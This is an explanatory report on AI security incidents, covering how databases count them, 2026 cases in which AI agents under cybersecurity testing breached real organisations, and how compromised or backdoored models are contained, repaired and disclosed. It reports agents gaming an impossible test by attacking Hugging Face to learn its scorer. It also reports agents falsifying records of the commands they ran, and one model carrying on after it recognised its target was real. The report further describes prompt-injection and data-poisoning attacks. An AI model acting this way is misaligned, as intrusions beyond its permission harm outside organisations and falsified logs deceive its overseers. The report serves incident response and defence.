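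Conversations can leak through prompt injection, as in EchoLeak, or through an ordinary account break-in. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that in July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron, who were looking for flaws to report to OpenAI, used Claude to exploit a flaw in the third-party software behind OpenAI's community forum. In less than three days they gained access to some forum users' ChatGPT accounts, including their conversations and potentially their connected email. A defence inside ChatGPT's model would not have helped, because the researchers did not need to go through the model. An operator can limit such a loss by deleting old conversations and connecting fewer apps, though this makes the service less convenient. It can also cut off an intruder's access afterwards, but the intruder will still have whatever they have already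 read.

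## Which attacks and breaches have been recorded?

Public records show that attackers target AI systems and that AI agents have broken into real organisations, but they don't show how often either happens, partly because the collections count different things. EchoLeak has a vulnerability number, although Microsoft reported no attack on a customer. The LiteLLM malware, which users downloaded more than 119,000 times, could also appear in a database as a single entry.

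### What the public collections count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. The OECD classes an event as an incident if it involves actual harm, such as injury, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, and as a hazard if it could lead to such harm.

The monitor uses AI to summarise the coverage and explain why an event qualifies, which can blur the distinction between flaws that were discovered and flaws that were exploited. One entry, the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), concerns three flaws in Google's Gemini products. According to the summary, which mentions no victim, security researchers discovered the flaws and Google patched them. The automatic explanation nevertheless describes the flaws as exploited to take users'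 data. Someone who saw only the monitor's total couldn't distinguish this entry from a real theft.

The AI Incident Database groups news reports about the same event under one number. An entry dated May 2026 on its *Google Cloud* page appears to be number 1,534, so the database probably held around 1,500 incidents of all kinds by mid-2026. The entry covers a lawsuit in which Google alleges that a China-based network used Gemini to help build phishing websites. As described, the criminals used Gemini as a tool and did not attack it, so the incident belongs in a database of harm involving AI but not in a count of attacks on AI systems.

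MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It illustrates them with case studies of both real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. MITRE also runs a separate site where organisations can share reports of AI incidents. ATLAS helps defenders learn which attacks are possible, but it gives each technique one entry regardless of how often attackers use it.

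CVE records describe flaws in products, so they leave out attacks that need no flaw, such as logging in with a stolen password. They also don't separate AI from other software very well. For example, one of the flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 now has a CVE number, but it is in an ordinary program for storing software packages, so a search for vulnerabilities in AI products would miss it.

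| Collection | What one entry represents | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard in the news | Events that no journalist heard about |
| AI Incident Database | An event, with the reports about it | Events that nobody made public |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique or a case study | Repeated use of a known technique |
| CVE records | A flaw in a product | Attacks that exploit no product flaw |

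Pustozerova and colleagues combined some of these sources in a chart of the OECD monitor's incidents. A large fraction of the incidents involved language models and agents, and a significant fraction of those were security-related. The chart shows incidents increasing, but press coverage of AI has grown too, and journalists are more likely to write about a famous company or a new kind of attack than about another stolen password. News reports of incidents could therefore increase even if attacks did not.

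### Do attackers still prefer simple methods?

Pustozerova and colleagues cite Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) and Grosse and colleagues (2024) for the finding that attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise. More recent evidence suggests that attacks on AI applications have become fairly common, but attackers often still get in by familiar routes.

The most detailed figures come from a Ponemon Institute survey of 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results (IBM, 2026). More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%).

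In *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), IBM concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all organisations surveyed reported using such controls, so many organisations without an AI-related breach also lacked them.

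IBM's figures also include attacks on models themselves. Prompt injection cost its victims an average of $5.89 million, and model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, cost $6.07 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. These averages don't show how many such attacks took place, and they may depend on very few victims. A fifth of the 602 organisations surveyed is about 120, and 27% of 120 is only about 32. Every organisation in the survey had suffered a breach, so the 20% figure can't be applied to companies in general.

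Like the LiteLLM compromise, an incident at METR fits the older pattern. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March (METR, 2026). The key, a secret code, let them run public models through METR's account. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

Attackers' own use of AI is a separate trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models. IBM classifies one in four malicious breaches in its survey as AI-enabled, mostly through deepfake impersonation and malware. Impersonation serves much the same purpose as phishing, so AI may be making attackers' preferred methods easier to carry out and more convincing, and these findings do not show that attackers have stopped targeting passwords.

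### Losses without an attacker

Employees can also expose data by using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that these employees often mean well, but the organisation can't see how the tools process, store or share the information.

Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned on 5 May 2026 that someone had handled customer information with an unauthorised AI application, according to the *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) that its parent company, CB Financial Services, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 11 May. The information disclosed included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. On 7 May the company judged the incident material, meaning important to investors, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data.

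The bank's payments, customer accounts and core computer systems kept working, and the company expected no material effect on its finances. The filing doesn't name the application or give the number of customers affected. This was a security incident because it harmed the confidentiality of the bank's data, but a list of attacks would leave it out because the filing mentions no outside attacker. A business with no duty to file such a report might have told its customers and regulators but not the general public.

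IBM's survey suggests that security incidents involving shadow AI (unapproved AI tools) are common, though the headline number is hard to interpret. Cybersecurity Dive reports that shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. ITPro's *AI breaches aren't just a scare story any more* describes the earlier figure, 20%, as the share of surveyed organisations that had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, so the 43% may also be a share of organisations. Either way, it doesn't mean that shadow AI caused 43% of all data breaches, because every organisation in the sample had been breached and a breach can involve shadow AI without being caused by it.

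### Breaches by AI agents in 2026

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask a model to attack a practice target to find out how capable it is. The table compares how long the victims and the public took to learn of the breaches.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to the victim | Public disclosure |
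|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July; OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible; OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic and three organisations | The earliest in April | 24 July | 27 July to two organisations; Anthropic was still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July |
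| Google and three companies | May | Late July, when the testing company told Google | Google says it told all three, but press reports give no date | 18 September |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | No date in Fischer and Presta's account | No date in Fischer and Presta's account | About a month after discovery | By 23 September |

**OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some of the usual safeguards switched off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on the model hub Hugging Face, apparently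 to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process data sets for Hugging Face. They also obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI shut that system down, made some repairs and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

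Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It had already told law enforcement when it published its disclosure on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own part in the breach only after separate activity by the agents inside its network set off a further alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

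Two of the three outside investigators came from METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Their evidence is unusually good, but it has limits:

- The volume of data forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
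- OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the scope of their work.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.
- In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of which commands they had run. All the cases the investigators saw were small.

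The last point matters to anyone reconstructing an incident, since a complete log may still be partly false. The investigators also disclose that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to a real organisation's systems, and three organisations were affected in all. The tests used environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

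Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, where Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The model recognised at some point that the target was real but carried on. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before PyPI removed it. One of the systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

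Anthropic hopes this pattern means newer models behave better, but warns that three incidents are too few to establish this. It also considers the breaches more an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. Anthropic stands to benefit from that conclusion, and Opus 4.7's decision to continue is some evidence against it.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, and without Anthropic's review they might never have found out. Claude had used basic methods that defenders have known about for decades, such as exploiting weak passwords.

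Irregular was also testing Google's Gemini. In May, the model guessed a password to enter one company's system and used login details it had found online to enter two others. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* suggests these may have been the earliest breaches, but Anthropic dates its first to April. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

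Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google at first decided not to publish anything because it believed there had been no damage, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for flaws and report them, but the comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite people to look. Google says it informed the three companies and federal authorities. It confirmed the breaches publicly on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Until then, it had been one of the few major AI developers that had not disclosed such a lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

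**The Australian Medicare portal.** An OpenAI agent also breached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

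Whatever the law required, the victims depended heavily on the developers' decisions about disclosure. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, but took a month to inform the Australian government.

### Have there been tens of thousands of incidents?

A claim that tens of thousands of AI incidents have occurred means little without a definition of an incident and the name of whoever counted them. The AI Incident Database's numbering suggests a total of around 1,500, many of them unrelated to security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 cases in which a large developer's agent escaped from a test, faked its results or did something its user didn't want. An automated collection of news stories could be much larger, but it would include hazards as well as harm.

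Counting something other than incidents can easily give totals in the tens of thousands. Gray Swan's 2025 competition alone produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, all invited. The agents in OpenAI's test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in what most people would call one incident.

The number of incidents depends on how they are counted. Anthropic counts three incidents in six test runs, and the malicious package in one of those incidents ran on 15 systems. Irregular said that Google's breaches were "the same issue" that others had already reported and not a materially separate incident. That is reasonable for counting faults in a testing environment, but it makes less sense from the viewpoint of the three companies that Gemini broke into, because each had to change its own passwords.

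Even with an agreed definition, the records wouldn't give an attack rate, because they include only events that somebody notices and makes public. Suppose 1,000 attacks on AI systems succeed in a year, victims notice 10% of them, and 20% of those become public. The records will include 20. If 40% become public the following year, perhaps because of a new law, the records will include 40, although the number of attacks hasn't changed.

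Anthropic's review is a rare case in which the number of attempts is known. There were six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate can't be applied to a company's email assistant, because the runs were tests in which Anthropic had asked its models to attack something and had removed some of the usual safeguards. Anthropic could also search complete transcripts, which few victims can do.

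If an email with injected instructions sent the hypothetical water utility's repair crew to the wrong pump, the utility would probably not add the attack to any of these databases. The crew would find a working pump, and a supervisor might assume the assistant had made a mistake. Unless somebody went back and read the email, the utility wouldn't know there had been an attack to report.

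## How is a compromised AI system contained and repaired?

An operator can contain a compromised AI system much as they would any other system, by cutting off its access, saving the evidence and checking what it did. Repairing it is harder because, while staff can delete a hostile email or replace a stolen password in minutes, nobody can reliably correct one fault in a model's weights without affecting the rest of the model.

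Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) wrote *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the third revision of NIST's general guidance on incident response (SP 800-61). They note that when the previous version came out in 2012, organisations usually dealt with an incident within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They leave out detailed procedures because these change too often and vary too much between technologies.

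The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards consortium OASIS Open, supplies many of those details for AI in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) likewise proposes extending existing incident response to AI instead of building a separate system.

### Preparation

CoSAI recommends that an operator keep an inventory of its models, data sets, prompts and software dependencies, store secure backups, and practise restoring them. The operator should also decide in advance who can take a model offline. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for that decision, an engineer carries it out, and lawyers advise.

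Logs matter more for AI systems than for ordinary software. A model may respond differently when an investigator repeats the same input, so the saved output may be the only evidence of what it did. CoSAI wants operators to record the raw output along with the system prompt, the user's prompt, the model version, the retrieved documents and every tool call. Few operators can keep all this forever. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a compromise an attacker builds up slowly.

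In May 2026, CISA (2026) and its partners released the guidance on AI agents that the Australian Cyber Security Centre also publishes. TinyFish, a company blog, quotes its advice to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The hypothetical water utility could apply this by checking which of its assistant's actions staff could undo, such as issuing a work order, and which they couldn't, such as sending an email.

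### Detection

A hijacked agent usually keeps running and producing fluent, plausible text. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* notes that opaque decision-making makes monitoring and auditing harder. CoSAI suggests watching for unusual patterns in token use, document retrieval and tool calls. One of its sample procedures also scans prompts and documents for known attack templates, but this scan catches only familiar wording.

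The utility would probably do better to monitor actions. For example, software could flag any work order that takes a pump out of service when the sensor logs show no fault. This check would not depend on identifying hostile emails, but it would miss an attack that made the assistant ignore a real fault.

Outsiders may notice a compromise first, so Nelson and colleagues want organisations to have a channel for outside reports, including reports that one of their own systems is attacking somebody else. Such a channel has become more important for companies that run agents. However, it would not have been enough in July 2026, when Hugging Face detected an attack by OpenAI's agents but did not know whose agents they were.

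### Containment

Nelson and colleagues define containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication then removes the attacker's means of access and anything the attacker left behind, and recovery returns the system to normal use. An organisation sometimes lets an attack continue in an isolated environment to learn more about it. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department before doing this and warn that the attacker could use the delay to reach other systems.

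CoSAI recommends different containment measures for different types of system. For an agent, it recommends disabling tools and tightening permissions. For a model with memory, it recommends isolating the session and resetting the memory, and for a model that retrieves documents, it recommends quarantining the source. For a basic model, it suggests lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. This makes the output more predictable, but helps little if the model's most likely response is to follow the attacker's instructions.

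Some of these steps destroy evidence, so CoSAI advises investigators to make copies before containment. Following this strictly could leave an agent free to act while investigators copy a large database. The operator can revoke the agent's credentials immediately, since this deletes nothing, and then copy its memory before resetting it.

| Compromise | First containment step | Repair | Evidence that the repair worked |
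|---|---|---|---|
| Injected agent | Revoke its credentials and disable its tools | Remove the hostile content, reverse the agent's actions and restrict its tools | The same attack and variations no longer cause a harmful action, and staff have checked every action since the content arrived |
| Poisoned memory or retrieval store | Disconnect the store from the agent | Delete false entries or restore a checked backup, then rebuild the search index | Searches no longer return the false entries, and the remaining entries have known sources |
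| Backdoored model | Stop using the model and anything derived from it | Switch to a clean model or retrain without the poisoned data | The known trigger and variations fail, and records support the new model's origin |
| Tampered package | Disconnect affected computers | Rebuild them from clean copies and replace every credential they held | Files match trusted releases, old credentials fail and no unexpected programs remain |
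| Stolen weights | Block the transfer and the intruder's access | Close the intruder's route and warn those at risk; nothing recovers the copy | Logs show that the transfer stopped early, but nothing can prove that a thief deleted a copy |

The search index must be repaired separately because an email deleted from the mailbox may still be in the index. Retrieval software usually stores passages there as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. CoSAI therefore recommends rebuilding the embeddings after removing poisoned data. Nelson and colleagues also advise checking backups before using them, since a backup made after the attack may contain the same false entry.

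CoSAI published guidance on signing model files, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). An operator can check a model file's signature before restoring it.

### The utility's false work order

Suppose a repair crew arrives to take a pump out of service and finds nothing wrong with it. A supervisor traces the work order to the assistant and finds the injected instruction in the emails it had retrieved. The utility could respond as follows.

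1. **Revoke the assistant's credentials.** An administrator cancels its tokens for the mailbox and the work-order system and disables its accounts, because some services accept a token until it expires. This is much easier if the assistant has its own identity, as CISA and its partners recommend. If it shares an account with the dispatchers, they lose access too.
2. **Stop outward actions.** Staff hold every work order from the assistant that nobody has carried out, along with any unsent emails. They also pause the scheduling agent, which may already have assigned crews. Somebody phones the crews, since cancelling an order on a screen doesn't stop a person who is already closing a valve.
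3. **Preserve the traces.** The utility copies the original email, the system prompt, the assistant's memory, the retrieved documents and the logs of both agents. It asks the vendor to save its records of the sessions and the exact model version. The clocks on these systems may disagree, so investigators have to line up the times before deciding what caused what.
4. **Review the actions taken.** The review begins when the email arrived, which may be weeks before anyone noticed a problem. Staff check every work order, message and memory entry since then. They also go through the sensor logs for faults that the assistant should have reported and didn't.
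5. **Return to manual work.** Employees read the sensor logs and open work orders themselves, beginning with pumps that have no backup.

CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in an investigation. If an analyst asks another assistant to summarise the suspicious emails, that assistant reads the same injected instructions. The analyst should run the second assistant in an isolated environment with no access to the utility's accounts.

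When an injection comes from web content, CoSAI's sample procedure calls for filtering the document, alerting the security team and logging the incident. The utility also needs to reverse what the agent has already done, and the procedure has no step for this.

Some actions can't be reversed. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses an AI assistant that got its user into a gym class by removing another customer from the waiting list, and then couldn't undo the removal. Nobody had attacked that assistant, but a hijacked agent can also take actions that can't be undone. If the utility's assistant sent suppliers' correspondence to a stranger, reviewers can only establish what the stranger received and whom to warn.

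Before reconnecting the assistant, the utility deletes the email and any memory entries that came from it, rebuilds the search index and issues new credentials. It could first give the assistant read-only access, then let it draft work orders, and finally let it submit them with an employee's approval. The approval requirement should probably stay, because the model is as likely as before to follow instructions in another well-written malicious email.

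### Why nobody can patch a model like code

To fix an ordinary software flaw, a programmer changes the lines of code that caused it. Other programmers can read the change, test the affected functions and send the same correction to every customer. A patch sometimes breaks things, but programmers can usually see what the patch changed.

Each behaviour of a language model depends on many weights, which also affect other behaviours. Training the model to refuse one kind of request can therefore make it refuse similar legitimate requests or respond differently to unrelated ones. Developers can measure some of these effects, but they can't test every possible input.

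A prompt injection attack may leave no damaged component to replace, because an assistant running on untampered weights can still follow an attacker's instructions. Microsoft's repairs after EchoLeak blocked routes into and out of Copilot but did not remove this weakness.

### What different repairs leave behind

An input filter can block the email from the utility's incident within hours, so it is useful for containment. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long such measures should last, for example hours for an emergency workaround or two weeks for a temporary one. A filter alone is a poor permanent repair, because adaptive attacks usually got past each of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested.

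**Further training.** Developers can train a model on examples of the attack and the correct response. CoSAI recommends using material from incidents in later training, though this can backfire, as in the research Zorz describes. One two-step procedure removed nearly all backdoors, but ordinary training on clean data hardly affected those that Hu and colleagues had planted during pretraining.

**Unlearning** is training meant to remove a particular piece of knowledge or behaviour while preserving everything else. The developer has to know what to remove, which is difficult if nobody has found the trigger. A model that seems clean after unlearning may still keep the traces that *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* describes.

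**Returning to an earlier version** works well if somebody tampered with the model after that version was saved. It doesn't help if the pretraining data was poisoned, because every version derived from that training may have the backdoor. An older model can also be much easier to attack than a newer one. This was true of Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser tests.

**Retraining.** Training a new model without the poisoned data is the most thorough repair for a backdoor, but the developer has to find that data first. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, so removing 150 of the 250 might have prevented it, while removing half of 500 would have left enough for it to work. Those thresholds applied to one simple behaviour, and a developer wouldn't know them in advance. The new model would still be vulnerable to prompt injection.

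| Repair | Best use | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Blocking a known attack quickly | Low: another check on each input, and some legitimate messages lost |
| Further training | Making a type of attack less likely to succeed | Usually far less than the original training, plus new tests of the whole model |
| Unlearning | Weakening a behaviour that somebody has identified | Similar to further training, plus the work of finding what to remove |
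| Earlier version | Undoing a recent change | Low if a clean copy exists, but newer improvements disappear |
| Retraining | Removing poison whose source is known | Potentially the full training cost: reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra |

Restricting the assistant's tools is likely to achieve more for the utility than any of these. The utility can do that itself on the same day, and the restriction still works when the model makes a mistake.

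### How many clean tests are enough?

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack after a repair. The tester needs to know how often the attack worked before the repair. If the repair did nothing, ten attempts would all fail only about 3% of the time for an attack with a 30% success rate, but they would probably all fail for an attack with a 1% success rate.

There is a simple formula for the best conclusion that a run of clean tests supports. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

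(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 2.996. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, 300 clean trials in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and supporting a claim that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

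If attempts are independent, a model that fails 0.2% of the time has about a 55% chance of passing all 300 trials. An attacker who sent it 1,000 emails would still have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

The formula also holds only if the trials resemble the cases the system will handle later. Attackers violate this assumption because they can study the repair and look for wording that the tester didn't try. Passing tests on 300 slightly different copies of the old email is therefore weak evidence that the system will resist a new attack, and a backdoored model could pass a million tests that never include its trigger. The testing team needs to include people who know about the repair and are trying to defeat it. The 3/n bound is still useful for rejecting claims that are too strong even under favourable assumptions.

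The tests should also include legitimate tasks, because an assistant that ignored every supplier's email would resist the attack but miss real warnings about defective parts.

### When the operator can't make the repair

The utility depends on its vendor for much of this. It can log what it sends to the model and what comes back, but the vendor controls the servers, the model's weights and any records kept there. If the vendor deletes those records or replaces the model during the investigation, the utility may never find out whether the email alone caused the incident. It also can't return to an earlier model that the vendor no longer offers.

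CoSAI wants contracts to set out who does what in an incident. It later published a separate framework for shared responsibility, according to its 2026 review of its work. For the utility, useful contract terms would cover how long the vendor keeps logs, how quickly it hands them over and how much notice it gives before changing models. A small utility may have little power to negotiate these terms. In the power-grid scenario constructed by Thapa and colleagues, the response is slow partly because it is unclear what the vendor and the operator are each responsible for.

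When a model's weights have been openly published, the developer can replace a backdoored model on its website with a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Some users will have fine-tuned the model and shared the result under another name. They have to learn about the backdoor, recognise that their model came from the affected one, and decide to replace it.

Suspending a model can itself do harm. The utility's crews can manage without a maintenance assistant for a while if enough employees remember how to do the work. Other operators of critical infrastructure may have built a continuous process around a model, and Thapa and colleagues point out that such operators have few opportunities to stop and test. A vendor that withdraws a model because of one customer's incident can interrupt service for many others. Nelson and colleagues advise accounting for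 the disruption that recovery work causes and restoring essential services in the right order.

Automatic shutdowns need similar care. If the assistant switched itself off whenever it received a suspicious email, an attacker could keep it offline by sending one every morning. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends narrow, reversible automated responses that the organisation has approved in advance. The utility could automatically hold orders that take pumps out of service while keeping the assistant's other functions running.

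### OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts

OpenAI says it made repairs after its agents took over an internal system, then resumed its cybersecurity tests only four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Nelson and colleagues advise looking for signs of an incident beyond the systems known to be affected, and fixing the root causes before putting any system back into use.

When a credential has left its owner's control, copies may exist elsewhere, so the owner has to replace it. OpenAI could not have completed the repair by deleting the Hugging Face credentials it found among the agents' files.

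By Anthropic's account, its review of its earlier test runs was closer to what Nelson and colleagues recommend, and it found intrusions that two of the victims had missed. The review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts.

Both companies were describing their own work, and the outside investigators at OpenAI did not assess its repairs.

CoSAI recommends a review within one to two weeks of resolving an incident, while Nelson and colleagues want organisations to share lessons as soon as they identify them, even during recovery. Early sharing is often more useful for attacks on agents, since the same text may work on other companies' systems. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the Linux Foundation has asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange, draft guidelines for exchanging information about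 agent incidents and near misses. The utility could contribute the email that fooled its assistant, after removing its suppliers' details, and keep a copy to test every new model its vendor supplies.

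## How are flaws shared by many AI products disclosed and fixed?

The email that fooled the water utility's assistant might also fool assistants at other companies, including some built on different models. Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's established process for handling a flaw that affects many customers. Whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it, and the details become public later. This works fairly well for flaws in the software around a model, but much less well for flaws in the model itself.

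### How disclosure works for ordinary software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988, according to CERT/CC's *CVD Guide*. A typical disclosure goes like this:

1. The finder sends the vendor a private report that explains the flaw and how to reproduce it. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can contact them all.
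2. An authorised organisation gives the flaw a CVE number, so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same thing. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, each such organisation describes which vulnerabilities it covers.
3. Analysts score the flaw's severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which considers how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage would follow.
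4. The vendor writes a patch.
5. The vendor or the finder publishes the details, once the patch is ready or an agreed period has passed.

An AI product can go through this whole process. A researcher used GitLab's bug bounty to report a prompt-injection flaw in its platform, where programmers store and build software. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions, such as 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4. GitLab customers can check their version against this list to see whether they need to update.

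### Where the process breaks down for models

A researcher who gets the utility's assistant to open a false work order may not know whether to tell the company that built the assistant, the model's provider or both. The builder may not accept such reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 AI vendors and found that 48% of model providers had disclosure programmes covering AI, compared with 17% of other vendors. They want application makers to forward reports to the model's provider or say publicly which models they use.

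The recipient then has to reproduce the flaw. If an attack works only 5% of the time, a vendor who tries it ten times will probably never see it succeed and may close the report. A useful report therefore gives the exact model version and the number of attempts and successes. Even these details may not be enough if the model runs on the vendor's servers, since the vendor can change it without customers noticing. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference in which participants had to prepare statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes.

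People also disagree about what deserves a CVE number. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021) tried assigning CVE numbers to machine-learning flaws as a thought experiment, and concluded that some of the resulting questions might require a new approach to managing vulnerabilities. NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware and software, argues that a CVE number usually belongs to the framework or application that loads a model, not to the model. This makes some sense because customers can patch an application. But it also suits companies that publish models, and it leaves weaknesses that come from a model's weights without a number.

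*No CVE No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, reports that AI and vulnerability specialists formed a working group in August 2024 to decide which aspects of AI systems qualify for a CVE. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVEs related to machine learning, but they must be using a narrow definition or an old count, since EchoLeak and the GitLab flaw both have CVE numbers.

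The CVE Program may have little capacity to spare for models. Participants at an event it held in July 2026 said their vulnerability work had increased sharply, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI 'vulnpocalypse'* reports that analysts disagree about how serious the strain is.

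A flaw's severity depends on how people use the model. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green. The attack could be deadly in a self-driving car but might only mix up some apples at a supermarket checkout, so a single severity score for the model would be wrong for one of these uses. Analysts can disagree about severity even for one flaw in one product, as they did about EchoLeak.

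Step four is the hardest, because a vendor usually can't patch a model the way it patches code. If it retrains a hosted model, the change reaches hundreds of products at once, and each product's maker has to check that nothing else has broken. If the vendor never fixes the flaw, there is no obvious time to publish the details.

A report to one company does not reliably reach the others. Attacks often carry over between models, as they did in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told several companies about a flaw in their commercial language-processing models but received little response, and most of the companies did not fix it at the time.

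### What vendors accept, and what they exclude

Of the vendors Piao and colleagues studied, 40% ran a bug bounty and another 16% accepted reports without paying. Some gave only a contact address, and 36% had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often the policies included or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

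| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
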